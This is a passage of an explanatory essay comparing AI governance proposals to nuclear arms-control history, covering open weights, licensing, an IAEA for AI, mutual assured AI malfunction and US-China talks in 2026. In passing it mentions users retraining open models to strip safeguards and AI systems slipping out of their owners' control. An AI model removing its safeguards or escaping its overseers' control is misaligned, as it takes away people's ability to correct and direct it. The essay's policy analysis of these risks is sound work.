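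Other companies, many of them Chinese, publish the weights of their models for anyone to download. A developer cannot recall a published model, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. One company's restraint is therefore effective only until another publishes an equally capable model, much as the physicists' pact of 1939 depended on every laboratory keeping it. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also saw attackers using cheap open models in late 2026, but thought their methods were faster and cheaper rather than new, as CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

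Publishing a model for anyone to download lets outside researchers study it closely, and it means smaller companies and countries do not have to depend on a few American suppliers. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that secrecy can damage an organisation's own deliberations and the trust it needs for agreements with others. These are good reasons to publish most models, but weaker reasons to publish one that makes a specific kind of serious harm much easier. Restricting such a model for even a few months can be worthwhile if somebody uses the time to prepare.

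### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or exceeds human ability in every kind of thinking. Supporters of a government-run project argue that it could guard its work better than companies can and would answer to elected leaders. It might also end the race among American companies by merging them.

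Private ownership makes such a project quite different from the Manhattan Project. In 1942 no company had a reactor or a bomb design to protect, and the government paid for nearly everything. After the war it kept ownership of all fissile material. Today companies own the leading models and most of the computers that run them, and they employ the people who know how to build more. A government would have to buy these businesses, take them over or hire away their staff. Money is also less of an obstacle, since several technology companies each spend more on data centres in a year than the whole Manhattan Project cost, after inflation.

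A secret government AI project would not guarantee accountability either. It could keep Congress as ignorant as the Manhattan Project did, and give the public less information than companies do now.

A national project might also speed up a race with China. Stafford and colleagues (2022) modeled technology races by combining the fears of an arms race with the rewards of inventing something first. According to Hatz's summary, they found that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and that spending on safety can sometimes increase the risk because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. Suppose, for example, that each release has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and better safety work cuts that to 5 percent. If the developer then feels safe enough to make three releases instead of one, the total risk rises to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent.

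Supporters of state control reply that companies are already racing, and that a government controlling all of them could choose to slow down. It would probably do so only if it thought its rival was far behind or willing to slow down too. American leaders kept building the bomb even after they learned that Germany had no serious programme, so it is doubtful that a government project would lead to restraint.

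### Licensing on the nuclear pattern

Licensing would leave AI in private hands, as American law has done with nuclear power since 1954. A company needs a licence to run a reactor, and the regulator can refuse one. Hatz found that the works on domestic regulation were fairly optimistic. Several propose a single outside body with a clear mandate to audit developers and respond to incidents, and some propose that it monitor a system through development, testing and use.

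Wasil and colleagues (2024) propose borrowing a principle they call affirmative safety. The developer would have to show that its work keeps certain risks below limits set in advance, so the regulator would not have to prove that a model was dangerous.

Reactor builders can produce such evidence because engineers know how often pumps and valves fail and can combine those rates into an estimate for the whole plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of no more than one accident that damages the reactor core in 10,000 years of operation. Nobody can yet break an AI model down into parts with known failure rates. A developer relying on testing alone would need about 30,000 tasks without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 tasks. This result would hold only if the tests resembled real use and the model behaved the same way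 in both.

An AI licensing body would also start out knowing far less about the models than the companies that built them. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did not have this disadvantage, because it had inherited the government's own reactors and staff and knew more about reactors than the companies it licensed. Some of the works that Hatz reviewed suggest letting private auditors check a company's management and security while a public body tests the models for the most serious dangers. But auditors may hesitate to fail the companies that pay them, and a public agency can also be too protective of the industry it regulates, as the AEC was.

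Liability laws and reporting rules are less ambitious parts of nuclear regulation that may be easier to copy. Nuclear liability laws often make the plant's operator responsible for any damage, whoever caused the fault. They also require insurance, cap what the operator must pay and sometimes commit the government to covering part of the rest. Trout (2024) treats these laws as a precedent for AI disasters. The cap attracts investors, but also means that the company does not bear the full cost of a very large accident. Ortega (2025) recommends reporting rules like those for nuclear power and aviation, with developers deciding in advance which events must be reported. Neither measure requires anyone to calculate the chance of a catastrophe before a company releases a model.

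### An IAEA for AI

In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI suggested that the most powerful AI would eventually need an international agency like the IAEA. Others have since proposed that such an agency set safety standards, conduct research, inspect developers and help countries use AI. Hatz reviewed analyses of this idea and reports that most also stress its limits.

One objection is that the IAEA cannot make a determined government comply, as North Korea showed. Another is that inspectors would have to keep track of fast-changing software developed by many private groups. The pace is a serious problem because nuclear inspection developed slowly. The IAEA was founded twelve years after Hiroshima, and it gained the right to inspect all the nuclear material in most countries only later, through the NPT.

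It is also unclear what an AI agency could offer in return for inspections. The NPT gave countries access to civilian nuclear technology, which few of them could have developed alone. Companies already sell access to advanced AI almost everywhere, and countries can download other models for free. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, proposes a similar bargain. Member countries would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely and together restrict the supply of chips to countries that stayed out. This would give governments a reason to join as long as the members controlled the best chips.

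Many of the writers in Hatz's review have concluded that copying just one institution would be a mistake. They expect or recommend several overlapping ones, borrowing inspections from the IAEA, scientific assessments from the UN's climate panel and technical standards from the body that oversees civil aviation. Governments could set these up separately and start with the easiest. Governments are most likely to agree on standards and scientific reports, but these would not stop anyone from building a dangerous system.

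### Joint development and the problem of a locked-in lead

Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) revive the central idea of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which was to have an international body do the dangerous work itself. For AI, this could mean a single international laboratory with the sole right to train the most advanced models. Governments would have to give up more for such a laboratory than they do for CERN, the European particle physics centre to which it is often compared. CERN's members can run their own accelerators, and its results are public. A laboratory with a monopoly would require governments to stop their own companies from competing with it.

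The consultants of 1946 expected some country to seize the international plants on its territory, and they relied on the months it would then need to make a bomb as warning. An international AI laboratory would give much less warning, because an employee could copy a finished model's weights and take them to their own country, and the other member countries might not notice.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe a compromise, "NPT+", in which a limited number of countries would have advanced AI, follow rules on its use and share the benefits. It would need less intrusive monitoring than a monopoly. But it would divide the world into countries with the technology and countries without it, which is what many members resent about the NPT.

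Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that rivals will reject any plan that locks in one country's lead. They believe that the Soviet Union turned down the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the NPT succeeded because both superpowers were by then vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. They doubt that a broad agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

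The failure of the Baruch Plan is weaker evidence than it appears that countries reject treaties that lock in another country's lead, because Stalin would probably have refused a fairer plan too. Many countries accepted such a lead when they joined the NPT. Most of them were not competing to lead in nuclear weapons, and they gained technology and some assurance that their neighbours would not build the bomb. The claim is more convincing if limited to rivals that think they can catch up. China is in that position in AI, so it has little reason to sign a treaty that would freeze an American advantage.

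### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Deterrence does not require rivals to sign an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang adapt to AI the idea of mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt formerly headed Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

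*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a country trying to build AI far beyond human ability would threaten every other country, because it might dominate them or lose control of the system. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could begin with covert cyberattacks and bomb the data centres if those failed. A government that expected this would not try for a monopoly. The paper calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and argues that it already exists, since data centres are fairly easy to damage.

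Critics object that nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM a government would have to recognise a dangerous AI project before it was finished. Mistakes would be common even with good intelligence. As an invented example, suppose that 50 of 1,000 large AI projects are real attempts at dominance, and that spies correctly identify 80 percent of those but wrongly accuse 10 percent of the rest. They would name 40 dangerous projects and 95 harmless ones, so if all were attacked, about 70 percent of the attacks would hit the wrong target. American intelligence made a worse error in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when it greatly overestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would have.

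MAIM also works only while data centres remain easy to attack, and each government would want to protect its own, spread the work over many sites or hide it. The ABM Treaty addressed a similar problem by limiting missile defences, but the two sides had negotiated it and could check compliance by satellite. Baum and colleagues (2022), whom Hatz discusses alongside MAIM, suggest that rival AI powers could coexist if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI systems. That threat would discourage the sabotage that MAIM relies on.

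Sabotage might not achieve much either, as Israel's strike on Osirak suggests. Chips can be replaced, and an attack would leave the researchers and their methods intact.

Supporters can answer that even an uncertain threat can deter, since a government might hesitate to spend years on a project that a rival could wreck overnight. To reduce mistakes, Hendrycks and his co-authors want rivals to make their warnings and likely responses clear in advance, which would help. But MAIM is still closer to the preventive strikes that some American generals proposed in the 1940s than to Cold War deterrence, and it could start a war over a project that posed no threat.

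### General objections to the comparison

Many critics think AI differs too much from nuclear weapons for any of these ideas to work. They most often argue that AI, unlike a bomb, is useful in nearly every business. A government that restricted it would also give up medical research, cheaper services and economic growth, so limits would have to be narrower and would face more opposition.

Governments controlled nuclear technology almost from the start, so a treaty between them could bind all the important developers. AI development is led by private companies with customers and investors in many countries. An AI treaty would work only if each government could also enforce it on its own companies.

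People also disagree about what danger AI poses. After the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945, nobody doubted that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. No comparable event has settled the argument about AI, and experts dispute whether a catastrophe is likely and what form it might take. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that Hiroshima made radical plans politically respectable for a few years. The shock prompted the United States and the Soviet Union to negotiate, but they did not trust each other enough to agree on a plan.

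An AI system may also act in ways its owner did not intend. Nuclear deterrence could focus on the people in charge because a warhead stays in its silo until somebody launches it, but threatening a government does not restrain software that the government no longer controls. This difference could make cooperation easier in one respect, since no country benefits when a rival loses control of a powerful system. American and Soviet leaders had a similar interest in the locks on each other's warheads. Jeffrey Ding (2024) studied American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and found that sharing complex technologies requires close technical cooperation and considerable trust, because explaining them can reveal sensitive information.

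### US-China talks in 2026

The United States and China have begun with measures that need little trust. In 2024 they agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and their officials met in Geneva to discuss AI. In September 2026 they discussed AI again during their trade talks in the United States. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade talks arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

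Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. China announced the same two measures but still called the technology artificial intelligence, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) shows. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

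Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that these arrangements have no means of verification or enforcement and do not limit what either country can build. She therefore classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other, rather than as arms control. The Moscow hotline was a useful measure of this kind, but its users knew what a nuclear crisis was, whereas the American and Chinese announcements did not define an AI incident. A government that reported one might also have to admit that its systems had failed or that it had been testing something secret.

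Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue there would cover methods for testing AI and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the summit on 19 November, Xi called for cooperation on safety and Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

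The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He said at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and at another that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version would leave each side free to automate smaller attacks and to decide for itself what counts as major. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. Bessent's remarks, as AsiaOne reported them, did not cover the incident channel or the exchange of testing methods.

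The talks have not slowed the competition. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead. Trump and Xi still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce, and are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
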